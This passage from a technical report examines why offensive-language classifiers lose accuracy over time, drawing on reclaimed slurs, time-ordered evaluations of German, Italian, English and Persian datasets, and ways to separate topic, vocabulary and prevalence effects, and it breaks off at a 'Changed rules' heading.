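|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 100 |
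| 50% | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 60% | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| 90% | 900 | 100 | 100 |

If the reclaimed share of 1,000 uses of a slur rises from 10% to 60%, an unchanged classifier that flags every use goes from 100 false alarms to 600. Retraining it on current posts would teach it to allow the word, so it would miss the 400 uses that are still insults. Retraining would therefore remove only 200 of the 500 additional errors. The other 300 would remain because the *error floor*, the lowest error that any classifier with the same information could reach, has risen from 100 to 400. An operator who attributed all 500 to an outdated model would expect too much from retraining.

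In the notation used earlier, with y = 1 for a violation, the floor over all texts is

error floor = Σₓ p(x) × min[p(y = 1 | x), 1 − p(y = 1 | x)].

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve with the information it has. For a single word, it is highest when half the word's uses are reclaimed, so a slur that goes all the way from insult to accepted name becomes harder to classify and then easier again. A slur that is reclaimed only within the group it targets may stay near an even split and remain hard to classify.

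The calculation counts a false alarm and a missed insult as equally bad. With 600 reclaimed uses and 400 insults, flagging all of them does less harm than flagging none only if a missed insult is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator might reasonably judge missed insults to be that much worse if flagged posts only go to a moderator, but not if they are deleted.

Real posts are rarely identical, and the words around a slur often show how the writer means it. For example, writers may apply the slur to themselves. Groups sometimes change the spelling too. The friendly form of the n-word usually ends in "-a", and some Italians write "forcio", with two letters swapped, for a common anti-gay slur. These clues lower the floor, but experiments are needed to measure by how much.

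### How well systems recognise reclaimed slurs

The broadest comparison is a 2026 contest at EVALITA, an Italian evaluation campaign for language technology. For it, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*) collected 4,983 social media posts from 2020 to 2022 that contained words for LGBTQ+ people. The English posts came from a collection that Zsisku, Zubiaga and Dubossarsky published in 2024 in work on reducing false alarms on reclaimed language. Five native speakers judged whether the writer of each post used the word in a reclaimed way, and the majority view became the label. Nineteen teams trained systems on 60% of the posts and tested them on the rest.

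The table gives the results for systems that saw only the text. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The counts in the last two rows follow from the precision and recall that Ferrando and colleagues report for the best system in each language.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
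| Reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Reclaimed test posts found | 110 of 139 | 52 of 88 | 22 of 59 |
| Other test posts wrongly called reclaimed | 15 of 586 | 28 of 497 | 45 of 626 |

In English, the best system found barely a third of the reclaimed posts, and two-thirds of the posts it called reclaimed were not. It classified 88% of the test posts correctly, but a program that never called anything reclaimed would have classified 91% correctly. Teams could find more reclaimed posts only by accepting many more mistakes. The first English run of the system in *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) found 38 of the 59 reclaimed posts but wrongly called 336 others reclaimed, more than half of the posts that were not.

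Italian was easier partly because some words strongly predicted the label. "Forcio" and its variants appeared 61 times in the test set, always in reclaimed use, while "trans" was almost never reclaimed. A system could do well by learning which label goes with each word, but this would fail if outsiders started to use the "forcio" spelling.

Not all the low English scores reflect an error floor, because the labels are poor. Ferrando and colleagues print one English post as an example of reclamation, though its writer explains that they use a certain anti-trans slur only when talking about working on their cars. Agreement among readers was 0.16, so another five readers might well have labeled many posts differently. Better models can't fix poor labels. The models were also not the strongest available. The winning English team used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small language model, with a database of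 reclaimed terms. The three other teams that built their systems mainly around a generative language model used open-weight ones. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the best systems of late 2026 could do.

The contest also differs from moderation because its "not reclaimed" label includes posts that aren't abusive, such as neutral uses of "trans" and a Spanish post whose author complains that people in a Pride caravan shouted a slur at them. Ferrando and colleagues also selected posts containing words such as "pride" and "rainbow" to raise the chance of finding reclaimed uses, so neither the 9% in English nor the 19% in Italian estimates how often people on social media mean these words kindly.

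Perspective is known to flag reclaimed slurs, but other evidence on harm classifiers' false alarms is less direct. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Davidson and colleagues in which matching posts against a word list produced false-positive rates as high as 76% when used to separate hate speech from merely offensive language. That figure includes casual swearing as well as reclaimed slurs. There is no good estimate of how fast false alarms grow as a slur is reclaimed. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested models on posts from 2017 to 2022 and count reclaimed slurs among the changes that could affect the yearly scores, but they did not try to separate the effect of reclaimed slurs from the effects of new topics and other shifts.

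### Who bears the false alarms

Most people whose harmless posts are removed belong to the group that the rule against slurs is meant to protect. Ferrando and colleagues warn that such errors restrict their freedom of expression and can censor counter-speech, since people often quote or reclaim an insult to answer it. The errors also affect some members of the group more than others. In the Williams Institute study, 76% of those who identified as queer were aged 18 to 25, and most were cisgender women or nonbinary. If a classifier flags "I'm queer", young people in those groups will lose more of their posts than older gay men who never use the word.

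The overall false alarm rate can hide this. The invented example in the first section had 600 false alarms among 99,300 harmless posts, a rate of 0.6%. If all 600 were reclaimed uses of one slur, and the classifier flagged every such use, the rate for those posts would be 100%. An operator would see the problem only by measuring false alarms separately for posts that contain the word.

### Adding information about the speaker

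If a slur's meaning depends on who is speaking, the obvious remedy is to give the classifier information about the speaker. MultiPRIDE tested this in Italian and Spanish by supplying users' profile biographies. In one Spanish example, the writer's biography includes a reclaimed word for a lesbian. This fits their post, which greets a list of groups by similar names.

On the whole, though, the biographies did not help. The best Italian score rose from 0.898 to 0.902, and the best Spanish score fell from 0.778 to 0.738. Ferrando and colleagues compare 24 runs with and without biographies, including their own baselines, and 15 of them scored worse with biographies. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss 0.15. Some teams blamed uninformative biographies, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", for diluting the clues in the post with noise.

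In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) assumed that LGBTQ+ people are more likely on average to use slurs in a reclaimed way, and trained a model to estimate from posts and biographies whether each writer was LGBTQ+. Their best scores, 0.856 in Italian and 0.695 in Spanish, did not beat the organisers' baselines, which just attached the biography to the post.

A weak signal about who wrote a post may not reduce errors at all. Of the 1,000 posts in the example, 600 are reclaimed uses and 400 are insults, so passing every post makes 400 errors. Suppose a signal marks 90% of the writers of reclaimed posts and 10% of the insulters. Passing the marked writers' posts and flagging the rest gives 60 false alarms and 40 misses, which cuts the errors to 100. Now suppose the signal marks only 30% of the first group and 5% of the second, which may be closer to what a biography offers.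 The unmarked writers then account for 420 reclaimed uses and 380 insults. Passing their posts still makes fewer errors than flagging them, so the classifier would pass every post and the total would stay at 400.

A user's identity is a strong signal, but inferring it can put the user at risk. The MultiPRIDE task description invited teams to infer from profiles whether a user belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, and even their political orientation. A platform that did this would hold a guess about the sexuality of every user it checked, including some who had told nobody. If the guesses leaked, or a hostile government demanded them, those users could suffer far more harm than they would from a deleted post. Relying only on what people declare openly would avoid the guessing, but it would give the least protection against false alarms to those with the most reason to be discreet.

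Anyone can also claim any identity in a biography. If the exemption became known and half of the insulters in the example acquired the strong signal, missed insults would rise from 40 to 200. Even an accurate record of identity would leave some errors, because members of a group can use its slurs to hurt one another. Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022), in *Who Reclaims Slurs?*, present data showing that outsiders can also reclaim slurs in special circumstances.

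Information about the conversation may be a better choice than writers' biographies. It matters whether the writer is describing themselves, joking with a friend who replies in kind, or addressing a stranger who has asked them to stop, and a platform can often see this without guessing anyone's sexuality. MultiPRIDE did not supply the surrounding conversations, so its disappointing results with biographies don't count against this approach.

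## Measuring decay by training on the past and testing on later data

Word histories and surveys show how fast offensive language changes, but not how much accuracy a classifier loses as a result. An operator with an archive of dated, labelled posts can measure that loss directly by choosing a past date, training a classifier on posts written up to then, and testing it on later ones.

### The procedure

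1. Put the archive in order of date, and check that the same rules and labelling methods apply throughout.
2. Choose a cut-off date and train the classifier only on posts from before it. The vocabulary, the threshold and all other settings must also come from before the cut-off.
3. Leave the classifier unchanged and test it separately on each later period, for example each month.
4. For each later period, train a comparison classifier on the same number of posts from that period. Test both classifiers on the same remaining posts.
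5. Repeat the whole exercise with other cut-off dates.

The comparison classifier is there because later posts may simply be harder to classify. Write F(a, b) for the score of a classifier trained on period a and tested on period b. The raw loss of an old classifier then splits into two parts:

F(old, old) − F(old, new) = [F(old, old) − F(new, new)] + [F(new, new) − F(old, new)]

raw loss = change in difficulty + cost of old training data

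Suppose a classifier scores 0.70 on posts from its own period and 0.60 on posts from a year later, while a classifier trained on data from the later period scores 0.66 on those later posts. Of the 0.10 drop in the first classifier's score, 0.04 comes from the later posts being harder, and retraining on the same amount of newer data would not recover it. The other 0.06 comes from using old training data. Both training sets must be the same size, because a larger one usually gives a better score whatever its age.

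The performance lost by training on old data instead of newer data combines the effects of new topics, new word meanings and changes in how people label. An operator can use this measure to estimate how much retraining could improve performance, but not to determine why the old classifier got worse.

### Why a random split hides decay

Developers usually shuffle the archive and hold back a random share, perhaps 20%, for testing, so the test posts come from the same months as the training posts. If readers spent two weeks in May insulting a minister over a scandal, about 80% of those comments would end up in the training set, and the classifier would learn the minister's name and nickname before the test. A deployed classifier won't have trained on comments about next month's scandal. A random split therefore estimates F(old, old), which is useful for comparing designs but does not measure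 decay.

With a random split, the classifier also learns from posts written after some of the test posts. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this *temporal bias*. It calls the problem *spatial bias* when the test set has a ratio of malicious to benign cases that would not occur in a realistic deployment. A study of abusive language can easily have both biases if researchers shuffle the archive and then balance the classes.

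A random split can also put records of the same event in both the training and test sets. *RecallRisk-BERT* (2026), which classifies medical device recalls, reports lower scores for all three of its models when the test records came after the training records. It names overlapping recall events and changes in the records as possible causes but does not separate their effects. Comment threads pose the same problem because replies repeat each other's words.

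A time-ordered split does not always give a lower score than a random one. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) tested models that classify newspaper articles for an index of economic policy uncertainty. One model trained on articles up to 2005 reached an F1 of 77.1 on articles from 2006 to 2012, against 76.7 with a random split. The difference between the two splits can also depend on the cut-off date. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), on predicting ad clicks, found that a random split overstated how well models ranked likely clicks by about 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1 at one cut-off date, and by almost nothing at another. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), on testing malware detectors, calls this dependence on dates *temporal luck* and recommends averaging over several starting points. Few studies of offensive language have enough years of labelled data to do so.

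### German newspaper comments, 2018 to 2020

Justen and colleagues nearly followed the full procedure with their German newspaper comments, which run from November 2018 to June 2020. They discarded accepted comments at random until there were as many accepted as rejected, and used the word-count features described earlier. Software then searched through 15 kinds of classifier and combined the best ones.

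One model was trained on comments from the first 12 months, and a comparison model on the same number of comments drawn at random from all 20 months. Both classified the same comments from the last eight months, none of which had been in either training set. Over the whole test period, the first model had an F1 of 0.590 and the comparison model had an F1 of 0.632.

| Test month | Older-data model, F1 | Comparison model, F1 | Gap |
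|---|---:|---:|---:|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The older-data model's score fell by 0.182 between November and June. The comparison model, which was trained on comments from the test period, fell by 0.121 over the same months, about two-thirds as much. The gap between the two models grew from 0.038 to 0.099, and this increase of 0.061 is the part of the fall that older training data best explains.

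The gap between the two models is probably an underestimate of the decay. Only 32.7% of the comparison model's training comments came from the eight test months, so that model was also partly out of date. A model trained entirely on recent comments might have declined less, which would have made the gap wider.

The table shows the gap widening more like a step than at a steady rate. It averaged 0.036 in the first four months and 0.097 from March onwards, when the pandemic dominated the news. The step coincided with this new topic: the word "corona" appeared 123 times in the comments from January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in those from March and April. Dividing 0.061 by seven months to get a monthly rate of decay would hide this pattern.

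The fall in F1 may exaggerate how much worse the older-data model became at telling accepted comments from rejected ones. In June the model had a precision of 0.604, a recall of 0.605 and an F1 of 0.473. The F1 for a single class always lies between its precision and its recall, so these figures must be averages over accepted and rejected comments. Average recall fell much less than F1 did, from 0.661 to 0.605 for the older-data model and from 0.693 to 0.666 for the comparison model. One possible reason is that the mix of accepted and rejected comments changed from month to month, since the team balanced the classes only over the archive as a whole.

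In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues split the archive into five four-month blocks and reduced each to 5,007 comments. They trained a classifier on each block and tested it on all the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 on later blocks, but little or not at all on earlier ones. They suggest that this is because new stories build on old ones, so people keep using the old vocabulary while adding to it. A classifier trained on comments from 2020 would then have seen most of the words used in 2019, while one trained on comments from 2019 would not have seen the words added in 2020.

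Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, found a similar asymmetry in other social media comments, where models trained on one period generally did better on past than on future test sets. In the German data, though, the order of the blocks could exaggerate the asymmetry. The pandemic block came last, so it was a forward test for every classifier trained on an earlier block and never a backward test. If its comments were unusually hard to classify, they would increase only the forward losses. The 0.31 loss is also the largest among all the pairs of blocks, not a typical one.

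### Italian tweets, 2015 to 2019

Justen and colleagues knew of only one earlier study, by Komal Florio and colleagues in 2020, that had measured decay in classifiers of abusive language. Franzese and colleagues were still citing it in November 2026 as evidence that the performance of hate speech classifiers drops sharply over time.

Florio and colleagues trained two classifiers on about 11,000 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017, many of them collected with keywords about immigrants and religious minorities. They tested both on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets each, from September 2018 to February 2019. One was a support vector machine (SVM), an older, simpler method that looks for the best dividing line between two classes. The other was AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, a neural network that learns from large amounts of unlabelled text before developers *fine-tune* it (train it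 further) on labelled examples. The F1 scores in this table are for the hateful class only.

| Test month | Hateful tweets | AlBERTo precision | AlBERTo recall | AlBERTo F1 | SVM F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| September 2018 | 32.5% | 0.600 | 0.535 | 0.557 | 0.540 |
| October 2018 | 17.1% | 0.399 | 0.691 | 0.503 | 0.441 |
| November 2018 | 15.8% | 0.348 | 0.641 | 0.448 | 0.387 |
| December 2018 | 15.9% | 0.331 | 0.703 | 0.445 | 0.390 |
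| January 2019 | 9.8% | 0.258 | 0.629 | 0.360 | 0.313 |
| February 2019 | 8.6% | 0.218 | 0.707 | 0.330 | 0.256 |

AlBERTo's F1 on hateful tweets fell by 0.227 and the SVM's by 0.284, and later papers quote these figures. Both drops came from much lower precision. Failing to recognise new insults would have lowered recall, but recall rose from 0.535 to 0.707 for AlBERTo and from 0.602 to 0.686 for the SVM. The share of hateful tweets also fell by almost three-quarters, which lowers precision by itself. Macro F1, which gives harmless tweets equal weight, fell by only 0.093 for AlBERTo and 0.123 for the SVM.

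Florio and colleagues doubted that the fall in hateful tweets was entirely real, because the labelling may have changed as well as the tweets. The same people labelled the tweets every month, but their instructions used examples from earlier years, which may have made them label the newest tweets inconsistently.

The training tweets, which Twitter's interface had cut off at 140 characters, also averaged only 24 words, while the test tweets were complete and averaged 38. This difference may have lowered the scores overall, but it applied to all six test months, so it doesn't explain the month-to-month decline well. The newest training tweets were at least eight months old when the tests began, so the table doesn't show how well a classifier performs in the first months after its training data ends.

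### How much recent data, and how much old data

The Italian team also tried training on recent tweets. With a *sliding window*, they trained on one month and tested on the next, and with a *growing window*, they trained on all months from September 2018 up to the test period. Macro F1 is the safer measure here because most of the hateful-class F1 scores reported for AlBERTo's sliding window are identical to those for the old training data, apparently because of a copying error.

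In October 2018, AlBERTo scored 0.674 when trained on the 11,000 old tweets from 2015 to 2017 and 0.679 when trained on tweets from September, so the old tweets were still nearly as useful. By February 2019, it scored 0.587 with the old tweets, 0.673 with about 2,000 tweets from January alone and 0.679 with the growing window. The SVM scored 0.517, 0.592 and 0.624 with the same three training sets, so for both models a single month of recent tweets had become more useful than the much larger old set.

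In this study, the February result for the growing window comes closest to comparing training sets of equal size, because the window held about 10,000 tweets by then. AlBERTo scored 0.092 higher when trained on that window than on the old data, and the SVM scored 0.107 higher. The amount of training data can't explain those differences, but collection methods may explain part of them, because the recent training tweets came from the same stream as the test tweets and were just as long.

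Adding the old tweets to the recent ones lowered AlBERTo's macro F1 in nine of ten comparisons, usually by less than 0.03. It raised the SVM's F1 for hateful tweets by an average of 0.066 with the sliding window and 0.025 with the growing one, but hardly changed the SVM's macro F1. Florio and colleagues think that fine-tuning focuses AlBERTo on specific, timely details, so old examples become noise, whereas the SVM needs a large amount of training data.

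That may be right, but the effect on AlBERTo is close to the size of random variation. In October, only the September tweets were available for either window, so both set-ups with old tweets added used the same training data. AlBERTo still scored 0.677 in one and 0.694 in the other, with each figure averaged over five runs. Operators should use their own archives to test how old data affects a classifier before deleting any of it.

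Florio and colleagues estimated that training data for AlBERTo should be no more than six months older than the text it will classify, but their experiments don't show that the limit is six months. The recent training tweets were at most about five months older than the test tweets, and the old ones were at least nine months older by the time the team combined the two sets. The team tested nothing in between, so the limit could be anywhere in that range, or there may be no sharp limit.

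### Five tasks on Twitter

Text classifiers decay more on some tasks than on others. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) compared five tasks on English tweets, using ten BERT-type models. They fine-tuned each model once on older tweets only, and again on an equally large set that also included tweets from the test period. On average, the models trained only on older tweets scored 4.5 points lower on hate speech, 2.4 lower on recognising names and 1.7 lower on deciding what a name refers to. They scored 0.8 points lower on topics and 0.1 points higher on sentiment, but neither of these differences was significant.

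Ushio and Camacho-Collados attribute the pattern to names and events. "I think I'm in love" is positive in any year, but a tweet about a celebrity may make sense only to people who followed that week's gossip. Hate speech detection showed the same pattern as the tasks about names because researchers often collect hateful tweets by searching for particular events.

The dates of the hate speech data support this reading. The training tweets ended on 3 March 2015, and all 1,475 test tweets came from 4 to 14 March. Hardly any words can have changed meaning in 11 days. Every model misclassified the same 15 test tweets in every run when fine-tuned only on older data, but classified them correctly when the training data included the test period. Ushio and Camacho-Collados print two of these tweets, and both attack contestants on the television cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. The pretraining of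 all the models had included unlabelled text from that period, but they still performed worse when fine-tuned only on older tweets.

Some of the 4.5 points came from the mix of labels, since the training set of older tweets contained a smaller share of hateful ones. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados gave both training sets the same share, the average gain from including newer tweets fell from 5.2% to 3.1% of the score from training on older tweets alone, and it disappeared for two of the ten models. As in the German study, only about a third of the training set that included newer tweets came from the test period, so training entirely on newer tweets might have helped more.

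### Longer tests and newer ones

A few months is too short a period to show much about slow changes in language. Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga, in *Building for tomorrow* (2023), trained and tested classifiers year by year on three data sets spanning 6 to 19 years. Accuracy tended to fall as the gap between training and test years grew, but much less for book reviews than for social media, where the vocabulary varies more. This fits the Twitter results, though the data sets compared differ in task as well as in kind of text.

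Few archives of offensive language span many years. Franzese and colleagues complain that existing collections cover either only modern social media or historical periods with little connection to it. The most recent year-by-year test is in *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), which uses 10,000 Persian tweets, 1,000 from each year between 2013 and 2022. Three native speakers labelled every tweet.

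Bokaei and colleagues tested a language model on Persian tweets from each of the ten years. The model had been trained on another collection of Persian tweets, from 2020 to early 2023, so the tests on tweets from before 2020 run backwards in time. Its macro F1 was 88.4 on tweets from 2022 and 57.9 on those from 2013. That loss of 30.5 points is about as large as the worst loss in the German block test.

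Another model, trained on labelled tweets from all ten years, still fell from 90.3 to 64.0. GPT-5, which got no labelled examples, fell from 90.6 to 59.9. Most of the loss therefore reflects the early tweets being harder to classify, perhaps because of the more varied vocabulary that Bokaei and colleagues found in them.

Distance in time still lowers performance somewhat. The model trained only on recent data scored on average about one point higher than the all-years model on text from 2020 to 2022, but about eight points lower on text from 2013 to 2017. A constant difference between the two training collections would have shown up in the recent years too, so this is fair evidence that the gap in time matters. It also means that, contrary to the German result, a classifier can do badly on text from the past, at least when the gap is five years or more. But it is not a forecast of how an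 operator's classifier will do on future text.

### Which losses can be compared

| Study | Training text and test text | Comparison model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justen and colleagues, monthly test | 12 months; each of the next 8 | Same size, a third from the test period | F1 averaged over classes | Fell 0.182; gap grew from 0.038 to 0.099 |
| Justen and colleagues, block test | Five four-month blocks, in all pairings | Model from the test block | F1 | Loss of up to 0.31 forwards, little backwards |
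| Florio and colleagues, AlBERTo | 2015–2017; September 2018 to February 2019 | Recent tweets, nearly the same size by February | F1 for hate; macro F1 | Fell 0.227; fell 0.093, ending 0.092 below the recent-data model |
| Florio and colleagues, SVM | As above | As above | As above | Fell 0.284; fell 0.123, ending 0.107 below |
| Ushio and Camacho-Collados | September 2013 to 3 March 2015; the next 11 days | Same size, a third from the test period | Accuracy | 4.5 points below |
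| Bokaei and colleagues | 2020 to early 2023; back to 2013 | Trained on all ten years | Macro F1 | Fell 30.5 points, against 26.3 for the all-years model |

The raw drops for Italian and German are not directly comparable. The Italian drops of 0.227 and 0.284 are for the hateful class alone, so they are sensitive to the shrinking share of hateful tweets, whereas the German drop of 0.182 is an average over both classes. AlBERTo and the SVM can be compared because they were trained on the same data and tested on the same tweets.

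The gap between each classifier and a comparison model is a better basis for comparing the studies, and these gaps are much smaller than the headline losses. They range from 0.01 to 0.12 of F1 in the German monthly test, are about 0.09 to 0.11 of macro F1 in the last month of the Italian test, and are 4.5 points of accuracy on Twitter. They are still only roughly comparable, because accuracy and F1 are different scales and the comparison models were trained on different amounts of recent text. All three studies also used BERT-type or simpler classifiers, a limitation that Di Bonaventura and colleagues point out in earlier work on decay generally.

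These figures can't be converted into a loss per year, because the German gap jumped with the pandemic, the Twitter loss appeared within 11 days, and the Italian tests started when the training data were already at least eight months old.

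## Separating changes in word meaning from other causes of decay

A time-ordered test can show that a classifier trained on last year's posts does worse than one trained on this month's, but not why. Operators need to know the cause because the remedy depends on it. If people have started insulting each other over a new topic, the classifier needs new examples. If the platform has changed its rules, some of the old labels are now wrong. If violations have only become rarer, the classifier may not need retraining. Changes in word meaning are another possible cause, but they are hard to identify until the operator has tested for the others.

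### Dividing a loss between texts and labels

Drift can change which texts arrive or how people should label them, so one approach is to divide the additional errors between the two. Write R_old(x) for the classifier's expected error on text x according to the old period's labels, and R_new(x) for its expected error according to the new period's labels. E_old and E_new are averages over the texts of each period. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) adds an average E_S over texts of the kinds that occur in both periods, and splits the change in error into three parts:

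E_new[R_new] − E_old[R_old] = (E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old]) + (E_S[R_new] − E_S[R_old]) + (E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new])

The middle part comes from changed labels, and the other two come from changed texts. The shared texts are necessary because some new texts have no old label to compare, such as posts containing "covidiot", which no moderator had to judge in 2018.

Average performance can also change little when performance on posts containing a particular word drops sharply. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore looks for subgroups with large drops, after an expert sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop worth investigating.

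Semantic change belongs mostly in the middle part, but so do new rules, stricter annotators and any change in p(y | x) caused by abuse becoming more common. The same post also rarely appears in both the old and new data, so the calculation relies on a statistical estimate of which posts are comparable. An operator who can edit posts and pay people to relabel them can separate the causes more directly by changing one thing at a time and measuring the effect.

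### New topics and names

In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes of decay in five collections of posts in four languages. They trained BERT-type classifiers on 70% of each collection and tested them on 15%, comparing a random split with a chronological one. The table gives macro F1 and the recall for abusive posts, both from 0 to 100 and averaged over five runs.

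| Collection | Period | F1, random split | F1, time-ordered | Loss | Recall for abuse, random → time-ordered |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English tweets (Waseem) | April 2013 to January 2016 | 87.64 | 74.71 | 12.93 | 84.0 → 40.2 |
| Italian tweets | February 2015 to April 2017 | 74.85 | 65.13 | 9.72 | 50.4 → 31.4 |
| Spanish tweets | February to December 2017 | 73.44 | 72.67 | 0.77 | 55.0 → 42.4 |
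| Chinese Weibo comments | April 2012 to June 2020 | 77.52 | 76.81 | 0.71 | 64.2 → 74.8 |
| English tweets (Founta) | Ten days in 2017 | 92.09 | 91.39 | 0.70 | 83.8 → 77.4 |

Jin and colleagues sorted the abusive and harmless posts by date separately, so that the training and test sets had the same proportion of abuse. This rules out a change in that proportion as a cause of the losses. However, the two classes can have different cut-off dates, so some harmless training posts may be newer than some abusive test posts.

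They conclude that longer periods bring larger losses, but the longest period, eight years of Chinese comments about gender, had one of the smallest. They suggest the loss was small because the people who collected the comments searched for general terms such as "feminism" rather than particular events. Recall for abuse rose by 10.6 points while precision fell by 8.4, so the small loss also reflects larger changes that offset each other. A simpler classifier based on word counts lost 4.52 points of F1 on the same comments.

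By contrast, in the Waseem tweets, which Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016, most of the abusive tweets in the time-ordered test set were about *My Kitchen Rules*, the Australian cooking show that also caused problems in Ushio and Camacho-Collados's experiment. There, the contestant's name "Kat" had a correlation of 0.55 with the abusive label. In the training set, the most strongly correlated word was "sexist", at 0.16. The classifier missed more than half of the abusive tweets, although its precision on abuse rose from 82.6 to 88.0. It often missed tweets that named contestants, unless they also contained a gendered word such as "girls".

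The later tweets don't seem to have been harder to classify overall. Jin and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant, a language model that received no labelled tweets, and it scored 7.22 points higher on the time-ordered test set than on the random one. More of the later tweets contained swear words (8.4% against 5.6%), which may have made the abuse easier to recognise. The trained classifier's drop in performance is therefore more likely to come from its old training data.

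To test the influence of topics, Jin and colleagues deleted words from the Waseem tweets and repeated the comparison. They chose the words in two ways: from groups found by topic-modelling software, and from the words that received the most attention from the classifier in abusive tweets.

| Words deleted | F1, random split | F1, time-ordered | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.64 | 74.71 | 12.93 |
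| From the topic model | 84.75 | 73.21 | 11.54 |
| From the classifier's attention | 84.95 | 75.03 | 9.92 |
| Both | 81.76 | 72.11 | 9.65 |

Deleting both sets of words reduced the loss by 3.28 points, about a quarter. Jin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that topic changes caused most of the decay in their data. The deletion test doesn't establish this, since three-quarters of the loss remained, but the topic's full share could be well above a quarter because a tweet about a contestant is still about a contestant without the name. But the loss shrank because the random-split score fell by more (5.88 points) than the time-ordered score (2.60 points). The topic model's words included "women", "pretty" and "funny", which may help a classifier recognise sexism in any year.

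The cooking-show tweets are better evidence for the conclusion. So is the experiment by Ushio and Camacho-Collados, in which a loss appeared within 11 days. It isn't independent confirmation, though, because they used the same collection. Topic change probably caused most of the loss on the Waseem tweets, but Waseem and Hovy had used the show as a search term, so it made up a much larger share of their collection than it would of the posts on a live service.

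The conclusion is much weaker for the other collections. Jin and colleagues could not get useful topics from the software in languages other than English, so the Italian loss of 9.72 points remains unexplained. They also acknowledge that they explored only changes in topic, so they did not test whether changes in word meaning could explain the decay instead.

Other research supports the idea that names change fastest. *Mind the Gap* (2021) found that a language model's predictions got worse most rapidly for proper nouns and numbers, although common nouns contributed most to the overall decline because they are so frequent. In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) gave BERT extra training on a million unlabelled news comments from each of 36 months, then had it predict hidden words in political comments. Proper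 nouns made up under 5% of the hidden words and word fragments but accounted for 37% of the improvement from training on comments from the same month instead of all months.

This improvement barely helped classification. When Röttger and Pierrehumbert used the models to identify which of five political forums a comment came from, those trained on news from the right month scored 46.12 and those trained on news from all months scored 46.02. People in every forum were discussing the same events, so knowing the names did not help identify the forum. Training on labelled comments from the right month did raise the score, by about 5%. The task was forum identification rather than abuse detection, but the result is a good reason not to attribute every loss in performance to new names.

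The operator can test directly whether unfamiliar names are causing the errors by replacing each new name in the recent posts with a name of the same kind that was common in the training period. If the errors disappear, unfamiliar names caused them. The operator should try several replacements and use them in harmless posts too, because the name of a politician who attracted a lot of abuse in the training data could make the classifier flag almost anything.

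### New words

New topics often bring new words. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) gives the example of "caravandals", an anti-migrant insult from the 2019 debate about the US southern border. It reports that familiar violations on new topics are a more common challenge than entirely new kinds of violation.

Replacing a new word with an older equivalent, such as "covidiot" with "idiot", can show whether the new word caused an old classifier to miss an insult. If the classifier detects the insult only after the replacement, the unfamiliar word caused the miss. If it misses both versions, there is another problem. Di Bonaventura and colleagues did the reverse, putting recently coined words into older sentences.

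Counting unfamiliar words is a poor way to judge how much a classifier has decayed. Jin and colleagues measured the vocabulary shared by the training and test sets as the number of distinct words in both sets divided by the number in either. Switching from a random to a time-ordered split lowered this figure by 0.032 for the Chinese comments and by only 0.017 for the Italian tweets, yet the Italian classifier's F1 score fell by more than 13 times as much as the Chinese classifier's.

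### Changed prevalence

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.80 and flags 5% of harmless posts, and that prevalence falls from 20% to 10%. For 10,000 posts, the results are:

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations flagged | 1,600 of 2,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 400 of 8,000 | 450 of 9,000 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

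F1 falls by 0.09 although neither the classifier nor the language has changed. With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate (the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags) and π for prevalence,

F1 = 2rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π) + π).

To remove the effect of prevalence, an operator measures recall (r) and the false-positive rate (f) on recent posts and puts the old prevalence (π) into the formula. For AlBERTo's results on Italian tweets from September 2018 to February 2019, this correction eliminates the widely quoted fall in F1 for hateful tweets. With February's recall and false-positive rate but September's prevalence, F1 would have been about 0.64, higher than the 0.557 AlBERTo scored in September. The classifier had still decayed, since newer training data gave better results, but the fall in F1 did not measure that decay.

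The correction assumes that the remaining violations are as easy to recognise as before. If the most blatant abusers have left, recall will also fall, and the formula will not include that part of the loss in the effect of prevalence. The mix of labels in the training data also matters, as it did in Ushio and Camacho-Collados's experiment.

### Changed rules

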